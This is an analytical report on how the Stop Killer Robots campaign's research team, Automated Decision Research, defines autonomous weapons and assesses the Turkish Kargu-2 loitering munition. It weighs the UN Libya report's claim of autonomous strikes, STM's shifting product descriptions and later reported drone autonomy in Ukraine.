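# Automated Decision Research on the Kargu-2 and autonomy in loitering munitions

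## What Automated Decision Research is and what it counts as an autonomous weapon

The Kargu-2 is a small rotary-wing attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. It can fly itself, and its software can pick out possible targets in its sensor data. In March 2021 UN investigators named it in a report on the war in Libya, and it became widely known as the first weapon to have killed a person without a human decision. Most readers come to the subject wanting to know whether it did.

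Automated Decision Research (ADR) is one of the few groups that follow autonomy in weapons continuously and in public. It is the research team of Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so its conclusions reach diplomatic talks in which the campaign wants a particular outcome. In its *Frequently asked questions*, an undated page that mentions a UN vote of November 2023, the campaign states that there are "not yet verified reports" of weapons choosing a target, and the time and place of an attack, without human approval. This statement covers Libya only by implication, and its meaning depends on how the campaign defines an autonomous weapon.

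The Kargu-2 is a loitering munition, an armed drone that can wait over an area, then dive on a target and explode. Loitering munitions can take off before anyone knows exactly what they will hit. Kayser (2021) pointed out in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* that the time and place of the strike are uncertain, and that over land the area below is full of civilians and civilian objects. According to Kayser, this is why many current models reportedly require an operator to approve the strike.

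### The team and its products

Stop Killer Robots created ADR in 2021 and launched it in 2022. Kayser's December 2021 paper, written with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, was a preliminary output of the project. It described ten systems, including an Australian drone that fits in a grenade launcher, a 15-metre Chinese robot boat and the Kargu.

Automated Decision Research (ADR) opened its weapons monitor, a catalogue of weapons systems, in 2023. It held 25 systems by the end of that year, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary*. ADR's state positions monitor records what each government has said about autonomous weapons and how it has voted on them. That database grew from 173 country profiles at the end of 2023 to cover all 193 UN members plus Palestine and the Holy See, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025). ADR also sends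 out news briefings and writes papers, some of them close readings of diplomatic documents. One paper reviewed the 58 submissions that states made to a report by the UN Secretary-General and found that 47 favoured some form of prohibition or regulation.

The Automated Decision Research (ADR) name was still in use on 4 September 2026, when the team reported in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* that 130 states had backed a legally binding instrument since its monitoring began. It is harder to tell how many people now work under that name. Stop Killer Robots' *Our team* lists two ADR researchers: Sai Bourothu in New Delhi, who used to work on police and prison accountability, and Gugu Dube, who came from the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa. The campaign's more recent staff list, in *About Us*, has six people and no separate research team, though the head of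 policy's duties include research.

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* lists 52,877 Swiss francs for research and monitoring between August and December 2025. That is about 11% of the campaign's spending in those months, and less than half of what it spent on media and communications. The true share may be higher because the accounts list staff costs separately. Either way, the research operation is small and can't be expected to find out as much as a military intelligence service or a UN investigation could.

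### The definition, step by step

ADR's definition depends on whether a person approves the particular attack. Catherine Connolly described how an autonomous weapon works for the team in Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022). Someone activates the weapon, which can then apply force for a period without further approval. During that period, its sensors, such as a camera, heat sensor or pressure sensor, collect data, and the weapon compares the data with a target profile. The profile is a stored pattern, such as a shape, weight or heat signature, that represents the kind of thing to be attacked. The weapon fires or explodes if the data fit the profile and otherwise does nothing.

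The person who activated the weapon may know the profile very well and still not know what the weapon will hit, or exactly where and when. Connolly described this with a phrase from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), saying it is "the vehicle or the victim that triggers the strike". A profile also describes a whole class of objects, so anything that resembles that class closely enough in the sensor data matches the profile, whether or not the user had that object in mind.

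This definition does not require machine learning, a human target or a death, though people associate all three with killer robots. An ADR briefing paper listed by Stop Killer Robots argues against including the word "lethal" in the name of these weapons, because it draws scrutiny towards armed conflict and away from other uses such as policing.

The definition also depends on how a weapon is operating, not on its model. Stop Killer Robots calls sensor-based targeting "a function of a weapons system", and a system is functioning autonomously when sensor processing can trigger force automatically. The same drone may therefore be an autonomous weapon at one time and not at another, depending on how its crew has set it. For example, the maker of the Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in Kayser's survey, advertises an operator who watches a video feed and can stop the attack up to the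 last moment, but also offers a "fully autonomous" option. In the Libya case, a specification sheet can establish that a Kargu-2 has target recognition, but not which mode a particular Kargu-2 was in on a particular day.

Read literally, the definition includes weapons that armies have used for decades. Kayser acknowledged that weapons which detect targets and apply force to them based on sensor inputs "have been around ...", mostly as fixed defences with operators close by, and he also mentioned landmines. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, likewise accepts in *Killer Robots* that some autonomous weapons have existed for years. The campaign's statement that nobody has yet verified the use of such weapons therefore cannot be meant quite literally. It makes more sense if it refers to newer, mobile weapons that search an area and identify targets for themselves. The 2023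 review suggests this reading, since it discusses drones and loitering munitions in current wars, but the campaign would do better to state it explicitly.

### What falls outside it

The systems closest to autonomous weapons are those the campaign calls approval-based. They detect and classify possible targets, sometimes with the same software, but wait for an operator to approve the attack. One example in Kayser's paper is the Blowfish, a Chinese unmanned helicopter about two metres long. Its maker says it can recognise vehicles, drones and people, and it engages a target automatically once an operator has approved. According to Stop Killer Robots, most weapons with automatic target recognition currently work this way. The campaign still worries about them, because approval is little safeguard if the operator cannot form a well-founded judgement about what the strike will do. The two kinds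 may look identical from outside, since the difference can be a software setting, and the campaign concedes that it is hard to verify which functions a system performs autonomously and to what degree.

A remotely controlled drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person finds the target, usually on a screen, and gives the command to fire. This is true even if the drone can hold its own course or land itself, since those functions don't affect who chooses the target. Rifle sights that lock on to a target also fall outside the definition, provided the soldier picks the target and decides to shoot.

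Some systems only recommend targets for people to consider. Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender and the American Project Maven do this by processing large amounts of data, such as satellite images and phone records. The campaign does not class them as weapons, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover them. This leaves a gap for anyone concerned about machines shaping decisions about killing, because a hurried officer may accept whatever the system proposes. According to Stop Killer Robots, the campaign widened its mandate in 2025 to include such systems, while keeping the treaty on autonomous weapons as its main aim.

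Not everyone thinks such a dividing line is very useful. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both worked on the subject at the Pentagon, argued in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026) that people use the same words for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides for itself whom to kill. They see autonomy as a spectrum and think the useful question is how autonomous a weapon is. They point out that the Patriot missile system and the US Navy's close-in guns, both in service since the 1980s, can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human.

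They are right about design and regulation. A gun that defends one ship against missiles and a drone that searches for targets over a town for an hour both meet ADR's definition, but they are not equally worrying. For a single past attack, though, the yes-or-no question is fair, because somebody either approved that strike on that target or didn't, even if no outsider can now find out which.

### Which weapons the campaign would prohibit

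Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* proposes two prohibitions and rules for all other autonomous weapons, though the campaign's position is often mistaken for a call to ban them all.

The first prohibition covers autonomous weapons that do not allow for meaningful human control. The campaign's examples are weapons whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, and weapons whose mission (the time, the place, the type of target) could change during the operation without a person's approval. The second prohibition covers autonomous weapons that target people, even if the weapons are under human control. The campaign objects that such a weapon, even one that never made a mistake, would reduce a person to a pattern in sensor data and kill on the basis of a match. It calls this digital dehumanisation.

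All other autonomous weapons would stay legal but be subject to positive obligations, meaning things a state must do. Users would have to understand the weapon and the specific setting where they mean to use it well enough to predict its effects, and they would have to limit how long and over what area it operates. The campaign argues that combining prohibitions with obligations covers more than a ban alone, which would apply only to the worst weapons and leave the rest without rules. The ICRC recommends much the same structure.

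Applied to a loitering munition like the Kargu-2, the scheme gives very different results for one piece of hardware. If an operator approves every dive, the drone is outside the proposed treaty. Suppose instead that its crew sends it to attack armoured vehicles by itself, within a small area and for twenty minutes: it would probably be lawful under the regulations, even with soldiers inside the vehicles, because the campaign's wording is about systems that target humans "directly". Give it a profile of a human body and it would be illegal anywhere. (Terms shift here as well. The campaign keeps "killer robots" for the weapons it wants prohibited, whereas newspapers use it for nearly any armed machine.)

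The main forum for such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an agreement with 128 parties whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so in practice one determined state can block a result. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) discusses autonomous weapons under the convention in Geneva. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what sort of instrument it would be. The Netherlands, as chair, has worked these elements into a draft known as the rolling text. The group's mandate ran out in 2026, and the parties met in November to decide what should follow, with the United States, Russia and Israel resisting binding rules, as NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported.

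### The researchers' interest, and their sources

ADR has a conflict of interest. It belongs to a coalition of some 300 organisations that campaigns for a treaty. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and PAX sit on the committee that runs the campaign, and most of the campaign's money in 2025 came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. A confirmed case of a machine killing on its own would be very useful to the campaign. Any bias would probably lead ADR to see autonomy where the evidence is thin, and to choose wording that lets readers see it too.

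Even so, the team has been careful about whether autonomous weapons have been used, the point it has most reason to exaggerate. Stop Killer Robots reported at the end of 2023 that there were no verified reports of autonomous use of the weapons it was following in Gaza, Ukraine and elsewhere, and that the extent of the autonomy their makers claimed was often unclear. It asked readers to send in any reliable news report to the contrary. The first UN resolution on the subject was only weeks old, and an organisation willing to stretch the evidence could easily have claimed that such use had been confirmed. This does not make ADR neutral, but it is a reason to take its factual statements seriously and to read its choice of emphasis with more care.

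The sources limit the research more than the bias does. Kayser used company websites and military-oriented media that he considered trustworthy, noted that much technical information is not public, and invited corrections. Manufacturers are unreliable sources on autonomy. Some use it as a selling point and may exaggerate it, while others, aware of the public debate, stress that a human decides. The errors can therefore go in either direction, and consulting more company material will not remove them.

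Kayser chose his ten systems to illustrate a trend towards autonomy, and wrote that he was not arguing that all of them were autonomous weapons. The weapons monitor carries a similar warning. Inclusion means that ADR thinks a weapon's features are worth watching, which is a much weaker claim than most people will assume when they find the Kargu-2 on a website run by a campaign against killer robots.

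## How the catalogue assesses the Kargu and other loitering munitions

The fullest available text on how ADR assesses the Kargu is a single page in Kayser's December 2021 paper. The weapons monitor that followed takes much the same approach. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring*, ADR follows weapons that exist or have been announced as in development, if they have features "that might be informative to considerations around autonomy". Kayser used the same phrase in his introduction. At the end of 2023, ADR planned to add more systems to the monitor.

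Kayser described every weapon with a short overview followed by a list of facts such as developer, year, weight, range, flight time and payload, with a line on autonomy near the end. He included range and flight time because he was looking for weapons that could operate for longer, over a larger area, against more kinds of target and with fewer tasks left to a person. He expected autonomy to grow through many such steps, without a "watershed moment".

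Kayser warns that some makers use "autonomy" as a marketing word, and the warning applies to his own Kargu entry. Every endnote on the entry's autonomy line leads to either the October 2021 version of the product page from STM, the Kargu's maker, or an STM promotional video. Kayser could decide how much of STM's account to believe, but he had no way to test it.

*Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 loitering munitions, including all four in Kayser's paper, and quotes more of what the manufacturers said about those four than Kayser does. Readers can therefore use it to check some of his work.

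### The Kargu entry

Kayser lists the Kargu as a 7 kg drone, 60 cm across, that can fly for 30 minutes. He gives its range as 15 km and its communication range as 5–10 km, with no endnote for any of these figures. If both ranges are right, a Kargu can fly out of its operator's radio range, where nobody could approve or stop an attack.

Other figures suggest that the radio limits the drone's range more than the battery does. Watts and Bode give the range as 5 km, or 10 km with an added antenna. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, gives 6.5 km or 10 km, depending on the antenna, and a cruising speed of 20 metres per second. At that speed, the drone would cover 36 km in 30 minutes in still air. It could therefore fly well beyond its operator's radio range, though this doesn't show that anyone has programmed it to attack there.

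Kayser lists a 1.3 kg payload, with fragmentation and thermobaric (fuel-air) munitions among the options. Janes, the defence publisher, reported in 2024 that STM had until then offered only an anti-personnel warhead, which throws 840 fragments. If that is correct, the Kargu of 2020 was mainly a weapon against people and light vehicles. This matters for the campaign's proposals, which would prohibit any autonomous weapon that targets people.

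According to the autonomy line, the Kargu can navigate by itself, recognise and track targets, and "fire-and-forget" once someone enters target coordinates. The line also lists a ground station from which a user can approve the use of force or abort the mission. Navigation and target recognition aren't enough to determine whether a weapon is autonomous in ADR's sense, and "fire-and-forget" means only that nobody has to guide the weapon after launch.

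Operator approval is the important item, but Kayser wrote that the ground station "allows" the user to approve an attack, which leaves it unclear whether approval is required. Identical ground stations could control a drone that circles until someone confirms the target, which is approval-based, or one that dives unless someone aborts, which could be autonomous in ADR's sense.

Kayser was rightly cautious about facial recognition, which he called "reportedly" under development in one place and "possible" in another. One of his sources was a 2019 article in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet, which he read through Google Translate. Watts and Bode also report that STM was developing such software, but they cite the same article, so the two accounts are not fully independent. STM does not mention facial recognition on its current product page.

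The entry also treats the Kargu as a single product. Kayser wrote that the Turkish armed forces introduced it in 2020, although one of his endnotes cites a December 2017 Jane's article about Turkish special forces receiving it. Watts and Bode describe the Kargu-2 as an updated version of a drone that Turkey ordered in 2017, which may explain the discrepancy. A software feature that STM advertised for one version may not have existed in another.

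The entry's most important sentence for the Libya question is an inference. Kayser quoted STM's view that "ethically a human should be involved in the loop", then added that this did not make it technically impossible for a Kargu to engage a target autonomously. The inference is sound, because a company can build something it thinks nobody should use, or restrict a weapon through software that a later update could change. But it shows only that STM's ethical commitment doesn't rule out autonomous attack. Kayser cited no test, manual or technical description showing that the Kargu could attack autonomously.

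Kayser also left out half of the remark. Watts and Bode quote more of it from the same Nikkei Asia article he cited. Just before the sentence about ethics, STM's chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said, "Autonomous technologies are advancing so fast, but we are not there yet." That is a claim about what the technology could do, which is the subject of Kayser's inference. Güleryüz had an obvious interest in saying this after the reports from Libya, which is a reason to discount it, but Kayser should still have included it and explained why he was not persuaded.

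### Three ways to use the same drone

A hypothetical example shows how ADR's definition applies to a Kargu. Suppose its crew wants to destroy a military lorry.

If the crew knows where the lorry is parked, they can enter the coordinates and launch. The drone flies there by itself, perhaps without radio contact, and dives on that point. This is not an autonomous attack in ADR's sense, because a person chose the target, the place and roughly the time. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a later report on growing autonomy in weapons, makes the same distinction. The drone may still hit the wrong thing if the lorry has driven off and a bus has parked in its place, as an artillery shell could.

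Alternatively, the operator might find the lorry on the drone's camera and mark it. Tracking software keeps the lorry in view, and when jamming cuts the radio link, the drone still hits it. Sensor data guide the last part of this attack, but a person has already chosen the lorry. In its 2023 review, Stop Killer Robots defined autonomous weapons as ones that select and attack targets using a "generalized target profile", and one marked lorry is not a general profile. This attack therefore falls outside the definition too, but it is a closer case because nobody can call it off after the link fails, and the software might switch to a similar vehicle nearby.

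Now suppose the crew doesn't know where any lorries are. They give the drone a profile of a military lorry and an area to search, and the drone strikes the first object that fits the profile. Nobody has chosen that object, and the crew may not learn what it was until afterwards. Of the three attacks, only this one is autonomous in ADR's sense.

All three kinds of attack can happen without a working radio link, so evidence that a drone struck while disconnected doesn't show which kind it was.

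STM's publicity shows how hard it can be to tell the types apart. Watts and Bode describe a video from April 2018 in which STM advertised "fire-and-forget" attacks by entering coordinates. The video also shows the Kargu using target detection software to identify and attack a stationary pick-up truck. If the coordinates fixed the point of impact, a person chose the target, but if they only set where the drone started looking, it was searching for a match, however small the area.

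### The Mini Harpy, KUB and Drone 40

Kayser's other three loitering munitions raise the same problem. The table sets the makers' accounts, as he reported them, beside his own inferences.

| Weapon | What the maker says | What Kayser infers | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini Harpy (Israel Aerospace Industries) | An operator with a video feed can stop the attack up to the last moment, but the weapon also has a "fully autonomous" option | In that mode it most likely detects and attacks a target without approval | Which mode its users choose in combat |
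| KUB (Kalashnikov and ZALA Aero, Russia) | An operator enters target coordinates or the targeting payload supplies them; the operator can also upload an image of the target type | The payload supplies them through automatic target recognition | Whether the drone has the recognition software, and whether a person must confirm a match |
| Drone 40 (DefendTex, Australia) | It can distinguish the radar profile of a T-72 tank, but will never attack without human confirmation | Nothing beyond the maker's account | Whether the design enforces confirmation or the company only promises it |

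Later evidence supports Kayser on the Mini Harpy. Watts and Bode cite a trade article from January 2022, a month after his paper. It reports that the weapon can attack fully autonomously when it homes in on radio emissions, such as a radar's, but that an operator guides it when it uses its cameras against a target that emits none. So the autonomous option seems to be real, but only for a much narrower class of targets than Kayser's wording might suggest.

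Kayser's account of the KUB is weaker. He reported that it had artificial intelligence for recognising and classifying objects in real time. Watts and Bode traced this widely repeated claim to a 2019 advertisement for a separate ZALA product, whose fact sheet does not mention the KUB, and they could not establish whether anyone had ever installed the software on the drone. They quote Kalashnikov's own description, which refers to coordinates based on "an image from a target guidance payload". Kayser presented "automatic target recognition" as a fact, but it is only one possible reading of that description, since a person could be looking at the image.

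Watts and Bode's treatment of the KUB also has a weakness. They conclude that the drone appears to operate with a human in the loop, even when it searches for objects that match a preloaded image, because the operator authorises attacks on objects of that type. This is true in the usual sense if "authorises" means that the operator approves each match, but an operator who approves a whole class of objects before launch has started an autonomous attack by ADR's definition.

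For the Drone 40, Kayser reported the promise of human confirmation from DefendTex's chief executive without comment. He had answered a similar promise from STM by pointing out that it proved nothing about the technology, and he should have raised the same objection here. British forces had used the Drone 40 in Mali, but only for surveillance and reconnaissance, so that deployment offers no evidence about how it attacks.

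Kayser concluded that in most of the ten systems a human still decides whether to attack, but that many "could be configured" to work as autonomous weapons. His evidence is better for the Mini Harpy, whose maker advertises such a mode, than for the Kargu or the KUB. An autonomous weapon needs both recognition software and the ability to dive on a target, but someone still has to connect them so that a match triggers an attack, and make the combined system reliable enough to use.

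### How STM's description changed

Watts and Bode found that STM changed how it described the Kargu-2 after the UN report of March 2021, which they call the catalyst. Before then, STM appears to have advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes" and as using deep learning, a kind of machine learning common in image recognition. SavunmaSanayiST's *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone Loitering Munition System*, a page on a Turkish defence site, still mentions the two modes and the onboard machine learning algorithms.

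In a July 2021 press release, STM instead wrote that human operators had complete control of every mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". Watts and Bode found that more recent promotional material no longer mentioned the two modes or machine learning.

Kayser's line on autonomy mixes STM's claims from the two periods. "Fire-and-forget" comes from the 2018 video, while operator approval comes from the product page he viewed in October 2021, several months after the press release. He gave no date for the video, so readers cannot tell that STM made the claims about three years apart and that a scandal occurred in between.

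By June 2026, STM was stating on its product page that the strike is "fully performed by the operator". But deep learning was back as well, this time in a passage on swarms. STM advertises groups of Kargus that use it to detect, classify, recognise and track objects, and that share tasks and prioritise targets among themselves. (The page also gives the drone's maximum dive speed as about 150 km per second. The brochure has 150 km per hour.)

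STM has also developed a sensor that finds radio transmitters, such as air defence systems and the controllers of small drones. In the brochure, also titled *KARGU*, the company states that the drone can detect these targets autonomously and destroy them under human control, which would make it approval-based. The product page is less clear. In one passage, the operator steers towards the transmitter by camera, but in another, the Kargu itself navigates towards "a selected source" and dives, and STM doesn't specify who selects the source.

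The 2021 change to STM's web page is better evidence about the company's public relations than about its software. STM may have removed an autonomous attack mode, stopped advertising one, or corrected publicity that had always exaggerated. The new wording would not have altered drones already in service, and Turkey had ordered at least 500 by June 2020.

STM's use of "autonomous" for whole projects is no more informative. Yaylali reported in *STM secures first European export of Kargu and Alpagu loitering munitions* that an unnamed European NATO country would deploy the Kargu on armoured vehicles as part of an "autonomous systems project", a label that does not indicate who would approve a strike.

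### A comparison with Bode and Watts

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts (2023) analysed their catalogue's findings and compared its design with Kayser's. They kept much of his structure but covered only loitering munitions, 24 of them from ten countries. They replaced his single autonomy line with separate fields for autonomous attack, human control over targeting and autonomous flight.

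The separate fields are a clear improvement on Kayser's Kargu entry, which puts navigation, target recognition and operator approval on one line, so readers have to work out which of them matter. All 24 weapons appear to have at least some automated or autonomous navigation, so calling a loitering munition "autonomous" because it can fly itself would not distinguish it from the others.

The two studies' sources are more alike than the studies' difference in size suggests. Bode and Watts used brochures, government releases, press reports, other catalogues and social media posts. Where they could, they started with manufacturers and defence ministries, because press reports may be mistaken or deliberately misleading. This makes sense for a drone's weight or wingspan, but manufacturers and ministries have the strongest reasons to choose their words carefully when describing its autonomy. Bode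 and Watts had help from native speakers of Russian and Mandarin, whereas Kayser had used translation software.

Bode and Watts's work is also not entirely independent of the campaign's. Kayser and ADR's Catherine Connolly both commented on drafts, and Bode and Watts, like the campaign, call for a binding treaty. They are better placed to correct details, as they did with the KUB, than to judge ADR's approach as outsiders.

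The catalogue groups the weapons by main target: radars, armoured vehicles or people. The Kargu-2 is in the last group, which also includes weapons for attacking unarmoured vehicles. These groups overlap because many of the drones can carry different warheads. The Polish Warmate, for example, is listed as anti-armour in the companion report and anti-personnel in the catalogue. The Kargu has also become harder to classify, since STM now offers a warhead that it claims can pierce 300 mm of steel.

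Bode and Watts's main finding on human control agrees with Kayser's. Makers advertise most of the 24 weapons as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off a strike. Their example is the Harop, a larger Israeli munition, whose operator chooses the area where it waits, can redirect it in flight, inspects the target on video before approving an attack, and can still abort the dive. They worry that such control may become "more nominal than meaningful" as weapons search larger areas for longer and software does more of the targeting. That is plausible, but brochures can't show how long operators look at the screen or how often they reject a target. Bode and Watts therefore ask states to publish more about how people control these weapons and train to use them.

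Makers or outside observers describe at least eight of the 24 weapons, including the Kargu-2, as having target recognition. This count covers descriptions rather than working systems, and it includes the KUB despite the doubts about its software recorded in the catalogue. Automated Decision Research found references to artificial intelligence in only two of the weapons, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Kargu-2, which gives some reason to single out the Kargu.

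Bode and Watts go further, concluding that the weapons they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to find and strike targets without human intervention. The evidence for this is good for the Harpy, an older Israeli weapon that searches for radar signals and attacks their source, but much weaker for a drone whose maker advertises only automated flight and target tracking. The Kargu-2 falls somewhere between them, because STM once advertised an autonomous mode but never published a technical account of how it worked.

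Bode and Watts are more explicit than Kayser about the limits of such research. They write that they "cannot claim to know" whether anyone uses the autonomous functions in practice. They say even a complete specification would not show this, because armed forces have their own rules on when and how to use a weapon, and outsiders rarely see those rules. For the Kargu, finding out would take evidence from a particular attack.

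## How the Libya claim was made and how it has been weighed

The Libya claim comes from two paragraphs in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, dated 8 March 2021. Rešlová reprints both in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for the Red Cross's online casebook. The paragraphs describe an offensive against Khalifa Haftar's forces that the UN-backed government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020.

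### What the Panel wrote

According to the Panel, "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" attacked Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous weapon. The Panel said these weapons were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

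Because the Panel wrote "or", its sentence would still be true even if remotely piloted drones had carried out every attack on the convoys. In the next paragraph of its report, though, it described harassment by drones "and" autonomous weapons, so it evidently thought both took part. It did not identify a particular Kargu-2 strike by date, place or victim, or explain how it knew what the crews had programmed.

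It is also unclear whether the Panel was reporting deaths. It wrote "These suffered significant casualties" directly after naming the Pantsir S-1, an air defence system, and went on to mention the mode in which "these" operated to avoid jamming, so the casualties seem to be Pantsirs, perhaps with their crews. Bode and Watts also report that government forces struck a Pantsir with a Kargu-2. James Vincent, in a June 2021 article for The Verge that Rešlová also reprints, instead took "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's forces. Howitzers and rocket launchers supported the same offensive, so it would be hard to trace any death to one type of weapon, as Jack McDonald of King's College London pointed out at the time.

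As the lorry example illustrates, an attack without a data link need not be autonomous in ADR's sense. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly argued in *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* that if the Kargus only locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles.

The word "find" is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the weapon searches for its target after launch, which is what ADR means by an autonomous attack. But the Panel was describing a capability and introduced the phrase with "in effect". It could as easily have taken the idea from STM's advertising, which still mentioned an autonomous mode at the time, as from anything it learned in Libya.

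Specialists disagreed about how much to read into this. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the first to write about the passage, told Vincent that it "heavily implies" that machine learning systems took part in the attack. McDonald thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald's reading is closer to the text, and Bode and Watts reach the same conclusion.

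### The press and the manufacturer

The story spread in late May 2021, more than two months after the date on the report. Kallenborn's headline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists asked whether someone had used a flying killer robot in Libya and answered "Quite possibly". Other journalists put the claim first and the doubts later. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* opens by stating that a drone able to select its own targets "attacked soldiers during a civil conflict in Libya". The next sentence begins "If confirmed", and the article later says it is unclear whether any soldiers died. The coverage also introduced the idea of a "first", since the Panel's two paragraphs make no such claim.

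STM denied the claim. Its chief executive, Hakan Güleryüz, said the drone was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks on targets", a remark that Bode and Watts take from Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. He also said it could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". A company spokesperson later called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified".

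STM's denial contradicts its earlier advertising, although the company knows its own software better than its critics do. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its description of the drone rather than the drone itself. According to UNIDIR, supplying the Kargus breached the arms embargo on Libya, which gave STM and its customers another reason to keep quiet.

The remark about the button also doesn't settle what happens after someone pushes it. In *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, Marton describes a Kargu controller with separate "strike" and "abort" buttons. He argues that if the link fails after the operator presses "strike", the drone's software determines whether the object it detects is the programmed target. If he is right, the drone could still select what to hit after an operator pushed the button. But he offers no technical documentation for this claim, and he admits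 that he is speculating about how the crews programmed the drones in Libya.

### How the campaign's wording changed

Stop Killer Robots wrote in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* that the UN report had "revealed" the use of autonomous weapons in Libya, which treats the claim as established. The response is undated but was probably published during the weeks of press coverage in 2021.

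The campaign also misquoted the Panel. In its version, "autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down the fighters. It omitted the words "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or", which removed the possibility that ordinary drones had carried out the attacks. It put an ellipsis before the word "by", but the missing words came after it. It also left out the convoys, so that only people appeared as targets. The quotation is misleading, whether or not the campaign intended it to be. The campaign was more careful about novelty, writing only that this was the first time a UN report had noted such use.

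ADR's own publications were more cautious. In December 2021, Kayser attributed the sentence about data connectivity to the UN, omitted "fire, forget and find", and did not call Libya a first. He called Azerbaijan's use of the Kargu "reported but not confirmed" but did not apply that label to Libya. Leaving it out is reasonable if he meant only that the drone had been in Libya, but readers cannot tell whether he also accepted the Panel's account of how it attacked.

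In November 2022, Catherine Connolly's explainer for ADR listed the Kargu-2 and the Russian KUB as "systems of concern which are already in use". The drones themselves were in use, and armies had reportedly flown them in Libya and Ukraine. But the list came just after the definition of an autonomous weapon, so a hurried reader would probably conclude that autonomous attacks had begun.

At the end of 2023, ADR concluded that there were no verified reports of autonomous use "to date". Its review covered Gaza, Ukraine, Iraq and Syria, and Nagorno-Karabakh but did not mention Libya. However, "to date" would include 2020, so the conclusion is hard to reconcile with the campaign's earlier use of the word "revealed". Stop Killer Robots still had much the same wording in its FAQ in March 2025.

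The latest wording is considerably stronger. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing for governments, states that autonomous weapons "are now being deployed to the battlefield, for example in Ukraine", without the qualifier "reported" or any mention of verification. Its first linked source is a New York Times Magazine article from 31 December 2025. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), apparently a summary of that article, calls the drones semi-autonomous and describes some as completing the last seconds of an attack on their own. If a pilot has already chosen the target, that falls outside ADR's definition.

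Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) handles the same point better by referring to "growing reports" of deployment. The campaign's briefing does not mention the 2023 verdict or assess a particular attack, so it is unclear whether ADR's researchers have changed their minds or the campaign's policy staff have stopped using the qualification.

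### Reported and verified use in Ukraine

ADR distinguished reported from verified use in its account of the Saker Scout, a small Ukrainian attack drone. In its 2023 review, ADR wrote that Ukraine had "reportedly" used the drone in autonomous mode against pre-programmed military targets, though the extent of this use was unclear. This is compatible with the verdict on the same page, because a report can be credible enough to record without being confirmed. ADR did not explain what confirmation would require, but it asked readers for any "reliable news report", which suggests that good journalism might be enough.

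Two later claims are more detailed. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) adds that piloted drones later inspected the area and found the bodies, which led to the conclusion that the autonomous drones had killed them.

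An attack of this kind would clearly be autonomous in ADR's sense. The claim is also better sourced than the one about Libya, since a named person in the industry described the mode. But Kokhanovskyy makes drones, and he was speaking at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, as Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reported. Artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the two men, since the front was heavily contested. One test also wouldn't show that such attacks are routine. Ukraine's rules currently prohibit full autonomy at the final stage of targeting, and a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

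Reporting on the Ukraine test followed much the same course as the reporting on Libya. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) kept the words "if confirmed", but OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, called the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. The entry is dated a day after the story became public.

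The second claim concerns a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage said the drone's operators had sent it to the station to choose its own target. Its developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before reaching a tank.

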